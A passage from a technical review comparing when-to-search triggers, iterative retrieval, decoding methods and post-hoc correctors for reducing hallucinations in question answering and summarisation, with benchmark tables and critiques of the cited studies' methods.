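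Left-to-right models, which still dominate, have no filling order to randomise, but they can write several answers and compare them, as semantic entropy does. However, when Shah and colleagues compared independently sampled answers from LLaDA-8B, the best version reached an average AUROC of only 58% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Cross-chain entropy reached 80% on TriviaQA and 72% on HotpotQA under exact match.

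Correction would also have to work differently in an ordinary chatbot, which writes from left to right. A diffusion model can refill a gap using the text on both sides, but a left-to-right model must either rewrite everything after the doubtful token, as DRAGIN does, or edit the finished text through a new prompt, as RARR does. The 9-point gain from refilling is therefore not a good estimate of what correction would add to an ordinary chatbot.

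## Results on single-fact and multi-hop questions

Much broader comparisons exist for left-to-right models. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested 35 ways of deciding when to search, all with Llama-3.1-8B and BM25 over Wikipedia. They used 500 questions from each of six datasets, three single-fact (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA) and three multi-hop (2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). Their main score was answer-inclusion accuracy.

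### What one search fixes and breaks

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, used the same set-up and report the score of an oracle, an ideal system that searches only when the model would be wrong without documents. The oracle gets a question right if the model can answer it either alone or with the documents. Its score therefore reveals how many answers a single search fixed and how many it broke. On Natural Questions, the model scored 44.6% alone, 49.6% when it always received documents and 60.8% with the oracle, so

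fixed: 60.8 − 44.6 = 16.2 points

broken: 60.8 − 49.6 = 11.2 points

The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Dataset | No documents | One search | Oracle | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 73.6 | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
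| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

Retrieval helped most on SQuAD and HotpotQA, where the model could answer few questions without it and the retrieved documents made few correct answers wrong. On TriviaQA, retrieval corrected 50 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model could already answer most TriviaQA questions without retrieval, so there were fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that the documents could change.

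The gains also depend on how answers are scored. By exact match, one search added only 0.2 points on Natural Questions and nothing on 2WikiMultihopQA, and it lowered the score on TriviaQA by 7 points. With documents, the model probably gave longer answers, which contain the reference answer more often but match it exactly less often. For example, 49.4% of answers on Natural Questions from Rowen, a method that compares answers across languages or models, contained the reference answer, but only 0.2% matched it exactly.

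### Choosing when to search

A perfect trigger would score 11 to 13 points higher than constant searching on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and 5 to 6 points higher on the other three datasets. Real triggers achieved little of this gain. The table gives answer-inclusion accuracy in per cent, and the average number of model calls and searches per question across the six datasets.

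| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One search | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy trigger | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
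| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points (less on MuSiQue), so a gap of two or three points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

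The entropy trigger is one of 27 simple uncertainty measures in the comparison. The model first answers without documents. If the entropy at any token of the answer exceeds a threshold, the system searches once and the model answers again. On TriviaQA, the system searched for 22% of the questions and scored 4 points higher than with always searching. On the multi-hop sets, it searched for at least 95% of the questions, so it scored almost the same as with always searching.

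The choice of uncertainty measure made little difference, with the best and worst of the 27 less than 3 points apart on every dataset. The comparison with more complex methods somewhat favours the simple triggers, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier with each measure and reported the best one, but mostly left the complex methods at their original settings.

The call counts also understate how much computation some of the simple measures need. The study reports fewer than two model calls per question for measures that compare several sampled answers, so it seems to count a whole batch of samples as one call. The entropy trigger needs only one answer, so its count is accurate.

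Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured self-knowledge, their term for how well each trigger separated the questions the model could answer alone from those it could not. DRAGIN's AUROC was between 46% and 58%, close to chance. SeaKR reached 77% and 78% on SQuAD and TriviaQA, but 37% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where its uncertainty tended to be higher on the questions the model could answer. The entropy trigger was steadier, at 62% to 71%, but still far below the 94% that Obeso and colleagues measured for token entropy with the same model on TriviaQA. The two groups used different prompts and labels, which may explain part of the gap.

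DRAGIN and SeaKR also searched at least once for every question, including those the model could have answered alone. DRAGIN's good scores therefore probably come from its queries, since they can't come from skipping needless searches. This agrees with the earlier tests of FLARE and DRAGIN that changed only the query. Across all the methods, the correlation between self-knowledge and answer accuracy was practically zero.

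A trigger can work without any output from the model. Marina and colleagues trained classifiers on features of the question, such as its type and the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things it names. On most datasets these classifiers scored within about a point of the entropy trigger, without the extra model call. But page views did not produce the large gain seen on PopQA in 2022. On Natural Questions, a popularity trigger scored 49.8%, compared with 49.6% for searching on every question. PopQA deliberately covers very obscure and very famous subjects, so popularity is more informative there.

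### Why one query misses the second hop

On multi-hop questions, the best scores came from methods that can search repeatedly, although FLARE scored lower than the entropy trigger on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. As in the opera example, a single search can miss the second fact because the question does not name the subject of that fact. *KiRAG* (Fang, Meng and Macdonald, 2025) gives the example of a question that requires the 2001 population of the place where Kirton End lies. A search with the question can find the page on Kirton End, which places it in Boston, England, but the population is on the page about Boston.

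BM25 adds nothing to the Boston page's score for the word "Boston", because the question doesn't contain it, and a dense retriever's vector for the question reflects Kirton End and population figures in general. Either method may still find the page if it mentions Kirton End. Such chance mentions, together with comparison questions that name both subjects, probably explain why one search helped so much on HotpotQA.

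*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the retrieved text lacked the reference answer for 139 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 176 from TriviaQA, but for 338 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 331 from HotpotQA. The system averaged fewer than 1.2 queries per question on each dataset. The multi-hop counts somewhat overstate the number of failed searches, because the answer to a comparison question may be "yes", a word that the right passages need not contain.

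IRCoT, which *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) introduced, searches between the steps of the model's written reasoning. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran, it works as follows:

1. The system searches with the question and puts the results into the prompt.
2. The model continues its reasoning, and the system keeps only the first new sentence.
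3. The system searches with that sentence and adds the results to the earlier ones, up to 15 paragraphs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the reasoning contains the phrase "answer is:" or the system has completed eight rounds.

In the opera example, the first search finds the page on *The Glass Harbour*, and the model writes "*The Glass Harbour* was composed by Marta Ilves." A search using this sentence can find her biography, and the model can then write "Marta Ilves died on 12 May 1937, so the answer is: 12 May 1937."

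In the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, IRCoT beat a single search by 8.0 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, 2.8 on HotpotQA and 3.8 on MuSiQue. On the single-fact datasets, where further searches mostly add text that could distract the model, it scored 0.2 to 4.4 points lower. Fang and colleagues found the same contrast in the search results. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the top five documents included 75.6% of those needed with IRCoT, compared with 65.2% with a single search. For Natural Questions, both methods included 78.6%.

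AdaptiveRAG is designed to search repeatedly only for questions that need it. A small trained classifier sends each question to the model alone, to one search or to IRCoT. In the table above, AdaptiveRAG kept IRCoT's gains on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue but not on HotpotQA, and it lost less than IRCoT on the single-fact sets. The classifier was trained on other questions from the same six datasets, and the training partly used a question's dataset as a sign of its complexity. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the datasets, and could do worse on questions from real users.

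IRCoT's main weakness is that a false sentence it generates becomes the next query. Fang and colleagues' system, KiRAG, replaces the generated sentences with short facts extracted from the documents, such as "Kirton End; location; Boston". Exact match rose from 42.4% with IRCoT to 45.1% with KiRAG on HotpotQA, and from 25.1% to 30.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Part of the gain comes from a component trained on questions from the same datasets. The problem did not disappear, since KiRAG found fewer of the documents needed for later steps than of those needed for the first.

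*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) has the model list the facts a question requires, check which ones the retrieved text supplies, and write new queries for the rest. F1 on HotpotQA rose from 39.8% with one round to 44.7% with three.

### The same methods in another set-up

FLARE beat a single search on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. In *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026), it did worse than a single search on every dataset. Both studies use Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions per dataset, but Xie and Sun use a dense retriever, E5, and the top three passages. The table gives exact match in per cent. The row without documents comes from Hu and colleagues.

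| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.4 | 56.6 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 63.2 |
| Naive RAG | 38.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 62.6 |
| FLARE | 19.4 | 53.6 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 42.8 |
| IRCoT | 28.6 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 53.6 |
| Iter-RetGen | 40.8 | 63.0 | 39.6 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 62.0 |
| DRAG | 36.8 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 69.2 |
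| VOTE-RAG | 37.2 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 61.6 |

Iter-RetGen searches again using its whole previous answer. In DRAG, from Hu and colleagues, a copy of the model that has the documents debates one that does not, and a third copy picks the answer. VOTE-RAG, from Xie and Sun, has three copies write queries, pools the search results and takes a majority vote over three answers.

The scores for all the other methods match those in Hu and colleagues' 2025 paper to two decimal places, so the two papers provide only one experiment on FLARE between them. VOTE-RAG's 61.1% on TriviaQA can't be the result of a single run on 500 questions, because that would require 305.5 correct answers.

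Part of the disagreement with Moskvoretskii and colleagues comes from the model's score without documents. On Natural Questions, the same model without documents scored 38.6% by exact match in their study but 17.4% in Hu and colleagues'. With one search, the scores were almost equal, at 38.8% and 38.2%. Retrieval therefore appears to add about 21 points in Hu and colleagues' study and almost nothing in Moskvoretskii and colleagues'. The likely cause is the prompt, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed the model worked examples, which teach it to give short answers in the expected form. The two groups may also have sampled different questions.

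Results also depend on the retriever, particularly for single facts. In the FlexRAG tests by Zhang and colleagues, BM25's retrieval success rate on Natural Questions was 55%, compared with 76% for the dense retriever Contriever. On TriviaQA the rates were 62% and 68%. When the retriever is weak, other methods outperform a single search more easily, and skipping the search does less harm. One search lowered exact match on TriviaQA by 7 points with BM25 and raised it by 4 with E5.

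The retriever cannot explain all of FLARE's poor results, because FLARE did much better with E5 in Fang and colleagues' tests, which used Llama 3 and the full test sets. The table shows how many exact-match points FLARE and IRCoT gained or lost relative to a single search.

| Method and study | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (BM25) | −3.0 | +4.8 | +5.6 | −8.8 |
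| FLARE, Hu and colleagues (E5) | −18.8 | −7.2 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
| FLARE, Fang and colleagues (E5) | – | – | +11.6 | +1.0 |
| IRCoT, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (BM25) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +6.0 | +2.8 |
| IRCoT, Hu and colleagues (E5) | −9.6 | −13.6 | +8.0 | −0.6 |
| IRCoT, Fang and colleagues (E5) | – | – | +10.3 | +7.8 |

In Hu and colleagues' test, FLARE scored within 3 points of the model without documents on every dataset except StrategyQA, which suggests that it rarely searched. Models trained to follow instructions often give their wrong answers high probabilities, so a probability threshold that suited an older model may miss most errors. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' runs, however, FLARE searched between 1.4 and 4.1 times per question.

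StrategyQA questions have yes/no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, but FLARE scored 42.8% and SuRe, another method in the comparison, scored zero. Hu and colleagues extracted the final answers with fixed text patterns, which probably missed answers in an unexpected form. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect answer formatting more than knowledge.

Model size can also change which method scores higher. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) ran FLARE and DRAGIN with three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model. On HotpotQA, FLARE scored higher than DRAGIN with 7 billion parameters (20.3 to 17.5) and 32 billion (28.3 to 17.7), but lower with 13 billion (15.3 to 19.5). A ranking from one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is better in general. IRCoT's advantage on 2WikiMultihopQA is more trustworthy because it appears in all three studies.

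Debate and voting helped mainly on multi-hop questions. When Hu and colleagues added only the debate over queries to naive RAG, exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 14.8% to 16.0%. Adding only the debate over answers raised it to 26.0%, but lowered the score on Natural Questions from 38.2% to 34.4%. Another form of debate scored 18.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA without any documents, more than naive RAG. So this model often had useful knowledge but needed to reason at greater length to use it. The full method needs a lot of compute, with about ten model calls per question on StrategyQA.

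### Decoding methods in a search agent

Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, tested whether decoding-time correction helps a model use what it retrieves. They combined DoLa, context-aware decoding (CAD) and DeCoRe with two ways of searching, using Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B. In the first, the system searched once with the question and gave the model the top paragraph. In the second, the model searched as an agent using ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions.

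A ReAct agent writes a thought and then an action, such as "Search[Marta Ilves]". The system runs the search and returns the result as an observation, and the agent writes its next thought. The agent ends by writing "Finish" and its answer. Unlike IRCoT, which searches after every sentence, a ReAct agent chooses when to search and writes its own query. However, the model has to keep to the format. If it didn't, Murphy and colleagues' system stopped without giving a final answer.

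The table shows F1 on 500 HotpotQA questions and the share of questions on which the agent finished in the required format, all in per cent.

| Decoding | Qwen2, one search | Qwen2, agent | Qwen2, finished | Llama 3, one search | Llama 3, agent | Llama 3, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 19.5 | 47.9 | 39.5 | 34.7 | 62.2 |
| CAD | 21.7 | 28.5 | 74.5 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 50.6 |
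| DoLa | 20.2 | 32.6 | 68.2 | 39.9 | 35.7 | 62.6 |
| DeCoRe | 23.3 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 54.4 |

After one search, all three methods made Qwen2 worse. Murphy and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, since the single retrieved paragraph contained the answer for only 27.8% of the questions, and following a paragraph more closely does not help when the answer is missing from it. This explanation fits CAD and DeCoRe better than DoLa, which does not use the paragraph in its contrast. DoLa also lowered Qwen2 models' TruthfulQA scores when Da Silva and colleagues re-tested it, so it may not suit these models.

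With the agent, the same methods raised Qwen2's F1 by 7 to 13 points. Much of this came from finishing more often. If unfinished questions scored zero, the average F1 on the finished ones was

ordinary: 19.5 / 0.479 = 40.7

CAD: 28.5 / 0.745 = 38.3

DoLa: 32.6 / 0.682 = 47.8

CAD's answers were therefore no better on average, and finishing more questions could account for its whole gain. The same is true of DeCoRe, at 39.1. DoLa finished 68.2% of the questions, which would have given an F1 of 27.8 at the ordinary answer quality. On that basis, about 8 of its 13 points would come from finishing more questions and 5 from better answers. This split is rough because the additional questions the agent finished may have been harder or easier than the rest.

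In some individual cases, CAD did improve the model's reading of retrieved passages. One question from 2WikiMultihopQA asked for the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal, and a retrieved passage stated that "Ansegisel's father would be Pepin's paternal grandfather". With ordinary decoding, Qwen2 identified Ansegisel himself as the grandfather and stopped without writing the final action. With CAD, it searched for Ansegisel's father and found the right answer.

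Llama 3, which kept to the format more often on two of the three datasets, gained at most one point from any decoding method. CAD and DeCoRe often lowered its agent's scores. On HotpotQA the losses again came mostly from unfinished questions, but on 2WikiMultihopQA DeCoRe lowered F1 from 54.6% to 46.1% without changing the share of finished questions. Developers also have easier ways to fix formatting, such as forcing the output into a fixed structure, so Qwen2's large gains are weak evidence for using these methods.

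Changing how Llama 3 searched made a larger difference than changing how it chose tokens. On 2WikiMultihopQA with ordinary decoding, replacing a single search with the agent raised F1 from 35.7% to 54.6%. The text the agent retrieved contained the answer for 83.8% of the questions, compared with 19.0% for a single search. The collection held only the paragraphs that come with the dataset's questions, which makes searching much easier than on all of Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, where the agent searched Wikipedia, Llama 3's F1 was about 5 points lower with the agent than with a single search, largely because the agent failed to finish 38% of the questions.

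### Where each remedy helped

The table covers small open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compares retrieval with a single search against no retrieval, the other retrieval methods against a single search, and the decoding methods against ordinary decoding. "Mixed" means the direction of the effect differed between studies or datasets.

| Remedy | Single-fact questions | Multi-hop questions |
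|---|---|---|
| One search with the question | Helped on SQuAD and PopQA; mixed on Natural Questions and TriviaQA | Helped on HotpotQA; smaller or no gain on 2WikiMultihopQA; little effect on MuSiQue |
| One search, only when token entropy is high | Helped on TriviaQA; no clear effect elsewhere | No effect, because it searched almost every time |
| FLARE | Hurt on Natural Questions and SQuAD; mixed on TriviaQA | Mixed |
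| DRAGIN | Helped on TriviaQA; no clear effect elsewhere | Helped, with the clearest gains on 2WikiMultihopQA |
| SeaKR | Helped on TriviaQA; hurt on Natural Questions and SQuAD | Helped in its developers' tests; little effect in the 35-method study |
| IRCoT | No effect or hurt | Helped on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue; usually helped on HotpotQA |
| Debate or voting over answers | Little effect | Helped |
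| CAD | Hurt slightly when the passage was true | Hurt after one search; in an agent, helped Qwen2 and hurt Llama 3 |
| DoLa | Almost no effect on Llama 3 | Hurt Qwen2 after one search; in an agent, helped it on HotpotQA; almost no effect on Llama 3 |
| DeCoRe | Almost no effect on Llama 3 | Hurt Qwen2 after one search but helped it in an agent; mostly hurt Llama 3 in an agent |
| OSCAR's refilling of doubtful spans (diffusion models only) | Helped on TriviaQA | Helped on HotpotQA |

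## Results in summarisation

A summariser receives its source in the prompt, so retrieval loses its main advantage of supplying missing facts. Most of the remaining errors are statements unfaithful to the source. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a chat in which Pam needs someone to collect balloons and Robert asks her to text him the address. One model wrote that Robert agreed to help "by providing the address of the store". A web search could not have corrected this error, because the only evidence is in the chat.

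Retrieving information from outside the source can also make a summary less faithful to it. For example, a corrector might look up Marta Ilves and add her year of death to a summary of an article that does not mention it. In summarisation, targeted retrieval therefore usually means finding the passage in the source that supports or contradicts a claim.

### How often summaries contain unsupported text

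In RAGTruth, human annotators marked unsupported text word by word. If a summary of Ilves's biography gave the wrong year, they would mark only the year and leave the rest of the sentence unmarked. With these labels, researchers can test whether a method finds the error itself and not just the faulty summary. OSCAR's reported 41% cut in unsupported text in summaries was measured on RAGTruth.

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, used the marks to test how early a detector can notice an error. They cut sentences from RAGTruth summaries short at different points, which gave 213,000 fragments, and counted a fragment as unsupported if it already contained a marked span. Their own detector reached an F1 of 48% at finding unsupported fragments, and the best existing detector of similar size reached 33%. (F1 here counts fragments, not words.)

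On SummEdits, whose errors come from deliberate small changes to correct summaries, the same two detectors scored 78% and 73%. Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make by themselves. The SummEdits test also had equal numbers of supported and unsupported fragments at each length, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

To measure error rates, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark unsupported spans in about 112,000 summaries by four open models. The models summarised news articles from CNN/DM and XSum and chats from SAMSum, all standard collections. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one marked span.

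| Model | CNN/DM | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 70 | 83 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 55 | 56 | 52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22 | 39 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 25 | 30 |

Even the flawed summaries were mostly sound. In those generated by Llama 3.1 8B, the marked spans made up 8% of the tokens on CNN/DM, 12% on XSum and 23% on SAMSum.

The error rates depend on the judge and on whether sentences or summaries are counted. Harary and colleagues used MiniCheck, a trained checking model, and found that 12% of the sentences in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's CNN/DM summaries lacked support. If each summary had three sentences and errors were independent, 32% of summaries (1 − 0.88³) would contain an unsupported sentence, nearly twice the 17% that GPT-4o flagged.

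Both studies tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Error rates fell steeply with model size, so today's strongest models probably make fewer such errors on short news articles, but these results do not show how many.

### Context-aware decoding on summaries

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which favours tokens that the document makes more likely, did very well on summaries in early tests. In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested it on eight models with a = 0.5, measuring quality by ROUGE-L and consistency with the article by FactKB, a trained classifier. The table gives scores in per cent for four of the models, first with ordinary decoding and then with CAD.

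| Model | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | CNN/DM FactKB | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum FactKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 27.1 → 32.6 | 80.2 → 90.8 | 19.0 → 21.1 | 53.5 → 73.4 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 31.8 | 76.8 → 87.8 | 18.7 → 22.0 | 47.7 → 66.4 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 25.5 → 26.1 | 90.2 → 93.9 | 18.8 → 19.5 | 31.9 → 35.9 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 25.4 → 27.1 | 90.4 → 93.1 | 19.4 → 20.0 | 29.8 → 35.0 |

Both scores rose for all eight models on both datasets. In one case, a model summarising an obituary of the Irish actor Lally wrote that a "Westminister actor" had died "aged 82", although neither detail was in the article. With CAD, the model wrote that he was best known for *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*, a detail taken from the article.

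As in the question-answering tests, the instruction-following FLAN-T5 models gained much less than the others. Part of the other models' gain may have come from less random token choices. Shi and colleagues sampled the summaries, so ordinary decoding sometimes picked an unlikely token. When the logits without the article are nearly equal, CAD multiplies the differences between the logits with the article by about 1.5, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. A comparison using greedy decoding would have separated this effect from that of relying more on the article.

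Results on newer models are mixed. Tao and Agrawal tested CAD and their gated method on ToFuEval, a set of dialogues to summarise by topic. They scored the summaries with AlignScore, another trained measure of how well a source supports a summary.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | CAD | Gated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 68.9 | 64.6 | 71.0 |

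CAD raised the scores of both Llama models by 2 to 3 points and lowered Ministral's by 4. The gate never scored below ordinary decoding, but it did not improve on CAD for the smaller Llama model.

Adding a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the source takes less computation than CAD. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed bonus and two adaptive versions. On XSum, the fixed bonus gave Llama 3 8B a FactKB score of 66%, compared with 46% for CAD, with almost the same ROUGE-L. An adaptive version, which raises the bonus when the document changes the model's predictions more, added less than a point.

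This kind of bonus favours words from the source, whether or not the sentence uses them correctly. If Ilves's biography gives 1931 as the year of a premiere and 1937 as the year of her death, both years get the same fixed bonus. The mistake about Robert and the address also used words from the chat. The most elaborate version, which gives larger bonuses to tokens the model is attending to, might distinguish between the two years, but it scored lower than the fixed bonus on XSum for all three models tested.

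Three human raters preferred this version to CAD, giving it 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness against 3.8, and rated the two equally fluent. However, half of the rated texts were answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues also left ordinary decoding out of the comparison, so their results don't show how much any of the corrections improved on it.

### Checking each word against the source

Harary and colleagues took a more direct route and had a second model check the summary as it grows. They trained a small model, with 1 billion parameters, to estimate the probability p that the source supports the text so far. An unfinished sentence counts as supported if some sensible ending would make it so. At each step, the system checks every likely next token i and lowers its logit if p is below 0.5:

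new logit = logit + λ · log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a model summarising Ilves's biography gives 1931 a logit of 2.2 and 1937 a logit of 2.0. The checker gives "Ilves died in 1931" a probability of 0.1 and "Ilves died in 1937" a probability of 0.9. With λ = 1, the logit of 1931 falls to 2.2 + log(0.1/0.9) = 0.0, while that of 1937 stays at 2.0 and is now the higher of the two. Unlike CAD, this method can reject a wrong year that appears elsewhere in the source.

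An earlier method, lookahead, completes the whole summary for every candidate token and then checks the result. This is slow, and it can penalise a correct token for an error the model makes later.

The table shows results for 2,500 articles from each dataset. Faithfulness is the percentage of sentences that MiniCheck classified as supported by the article, and time is in seconds per summary.

| Model and decoding | XSum faithfulness | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum time | CNN/DM faithfulness | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | CNN/DM time |
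|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, ordinary | 66.7 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 71.7 | 18.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 1B, lookahead | 70.9 | 12.8 | 114.1 | 75.9 | 17.9 | 158.9 |
| Llama 1B, CAD | 70.1 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 75.5 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 1B, checker | 74.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 79.2 | 19.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3B, ordinary | 76.2 | 14.3 | 3.1 | 80.1 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3B, checker | 82.4 | 14.1 | 5.4 | 85.8 | 19.0 | 7.2 |
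| Llama 8B, ordinary | 81.5 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 87.9 | 19.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama 8B, checker | 87.0 | 14.5 | 7.2 | 90.8 | 18.9 | 9.2 |

The checker raised faithfulness at every model size, while ROUGE-L and fluency hardly changed. The gain in points shrank as the models grew, mainly because larger models made fewer errors to begin with. The checker cut unsupported sentences by between 24% and 30% for all three sizes on both datasets. For OLMo 7B, which is from another model family, the reduction was 16% on XSum and 20% on CNN/DM.

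CAD also improved faithfulness, by about 4 points. The sevenfold to tenfold delay in this test looks too high for a method that runs the model twice at each step, so the implementation was probably inefficient.

The checker's lead over CAD is less certain than it appears in the table. MiniCheck and the checker are both models trained to judge whether a text supports a statement, so they may make the same mistakes. When GPT-4.1 rated the summaries instead, the checker averaged 3.13 and CAD 3.05 on XSum, and the checker averaged 3.41 and CAD 3.34 on CNN/DM. Ordinary decoding averaged 2.53 on XSum, well below both. For the 8-billion-parameter model on CNN/DM, the rating rose only from 3.87 to 3.90, which is within the margin of error.

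### Web search against the source article

Developers who cannot change the decoding can correct a finished summary. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared two systems that do this on 819 news summaries from SummEdits. RARR questions each point of a draft and edits it where the evidence disagrees. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) also asks and answers questions about the draft, but then rewrites it more freely. Both used GPT-4o-mini.

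The table gives two scores out of 100 from a language-model judge, and the average probability, in per cent, that the corrected summary contradicts the reference summary.

| System and evidence | Factuality | Overall quality | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR, model's own knowledge | 62 | 65 | 40 |
| RARR, Bing extracts | 60 | 69 | 35 |
| RARR, Google extracts | 56 | 67 | 32 |
| RARR, DuckDuckGo extracts | 49 | 60 | 40 |
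| RARR, source article | 67 | 75 | 19 |
| CoVe, Bing extracts | 46 | 49 | 35 |
| CoVe, source article | 63 | 70 | 18 |

Both systems did best with the source article as evidence, which left roughly half as many contradictions as a Bing search. Vladika and colleagues conclude that correction needs external search, but RARR scored higher for factuality with no search than with any of the three search engines. Passages from full web pages brought in more irrelevant material than the engines' short extracts, and RARR's factuality score with them was only 50 or 51.

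One summary about the founder of Ozy Media shows how a search can lead to over-editing. The flawed version called the start-up "triumphant" and the company "thriving". RARR changed these words to "ailing" and "struggling" and kept the sentence structure. CoVe also corrected the description of the company's finances, but it added that the company had shut down and its chairman had stepped down, which the reference summary did not mention. It also stated that the chief executive had been arrested and, two sentences later, that there was no information about his arrest.

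In another case, the text wrongly said that a space telescope had helped "biologists". CoVe replaced the news with a general description of the telescope's purpose. When 25 people rated ten pairs of corrections, RARR averaged 68% and CoVe 54%. RARR's prompt contained six worked examples of small edits and CoVe's contained none, which probably explains much of the difference in style.

### A system that barely edits

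Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, went to the opposite extreme with a system named MECV. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Qwen-Plus, lists up to ten checkable claims in the summary.
2. For each claim, the system gathers the first 2,000 characters of the source article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results.
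3. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, each rate from 0 to 1 how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim.
4. If the average exceeds 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrites only the words at fault. The system repeats the process up to three times.

Averaging the two models' scores makes the system less likely to make corrections. If one model rates a wrong year at 0.9 and the other rates it at 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the error stays in the summary.

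Xie and Ni tested MECV on 100 SummEdits items, of which 43 were correct and 57 flawed.

| Method | Factuality | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81 | 74 |
| RARR with Bing | 60 | 69 |
| RARR with source article | 67 | 75 |
| MECV | 82 | 75 |

RARR's factuality scores were 21 points below the uncorrected score with a web search and 14 points below even with the right article, but these gaps are weak evidence that RARR did damage. Xie and Ni copied RARR's scores from Vladika and colleagues rather than running it, and the earlier study used a larger set of summaries and did not report an uncorrected score. The judges probably differed too, since Qwen-Plus scored MECV and GPT-4o-mini ran most of the earlier experiments.

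The mix of correct and flawed summaries matters as well. Without correction, the correct summaries scored 99 and the flawed ones 67, so the average was

0.43 · 99 + 0.57 · 67 = 81

Vladika and colleagues describe their inputs as hallucinated summaries. If most of these summaries were flawed, the fair baseline for RARR would be closer to 67 than 81, and RARR with the source article would have changed little on average. The table therefore cannot show how much harm RARR did.

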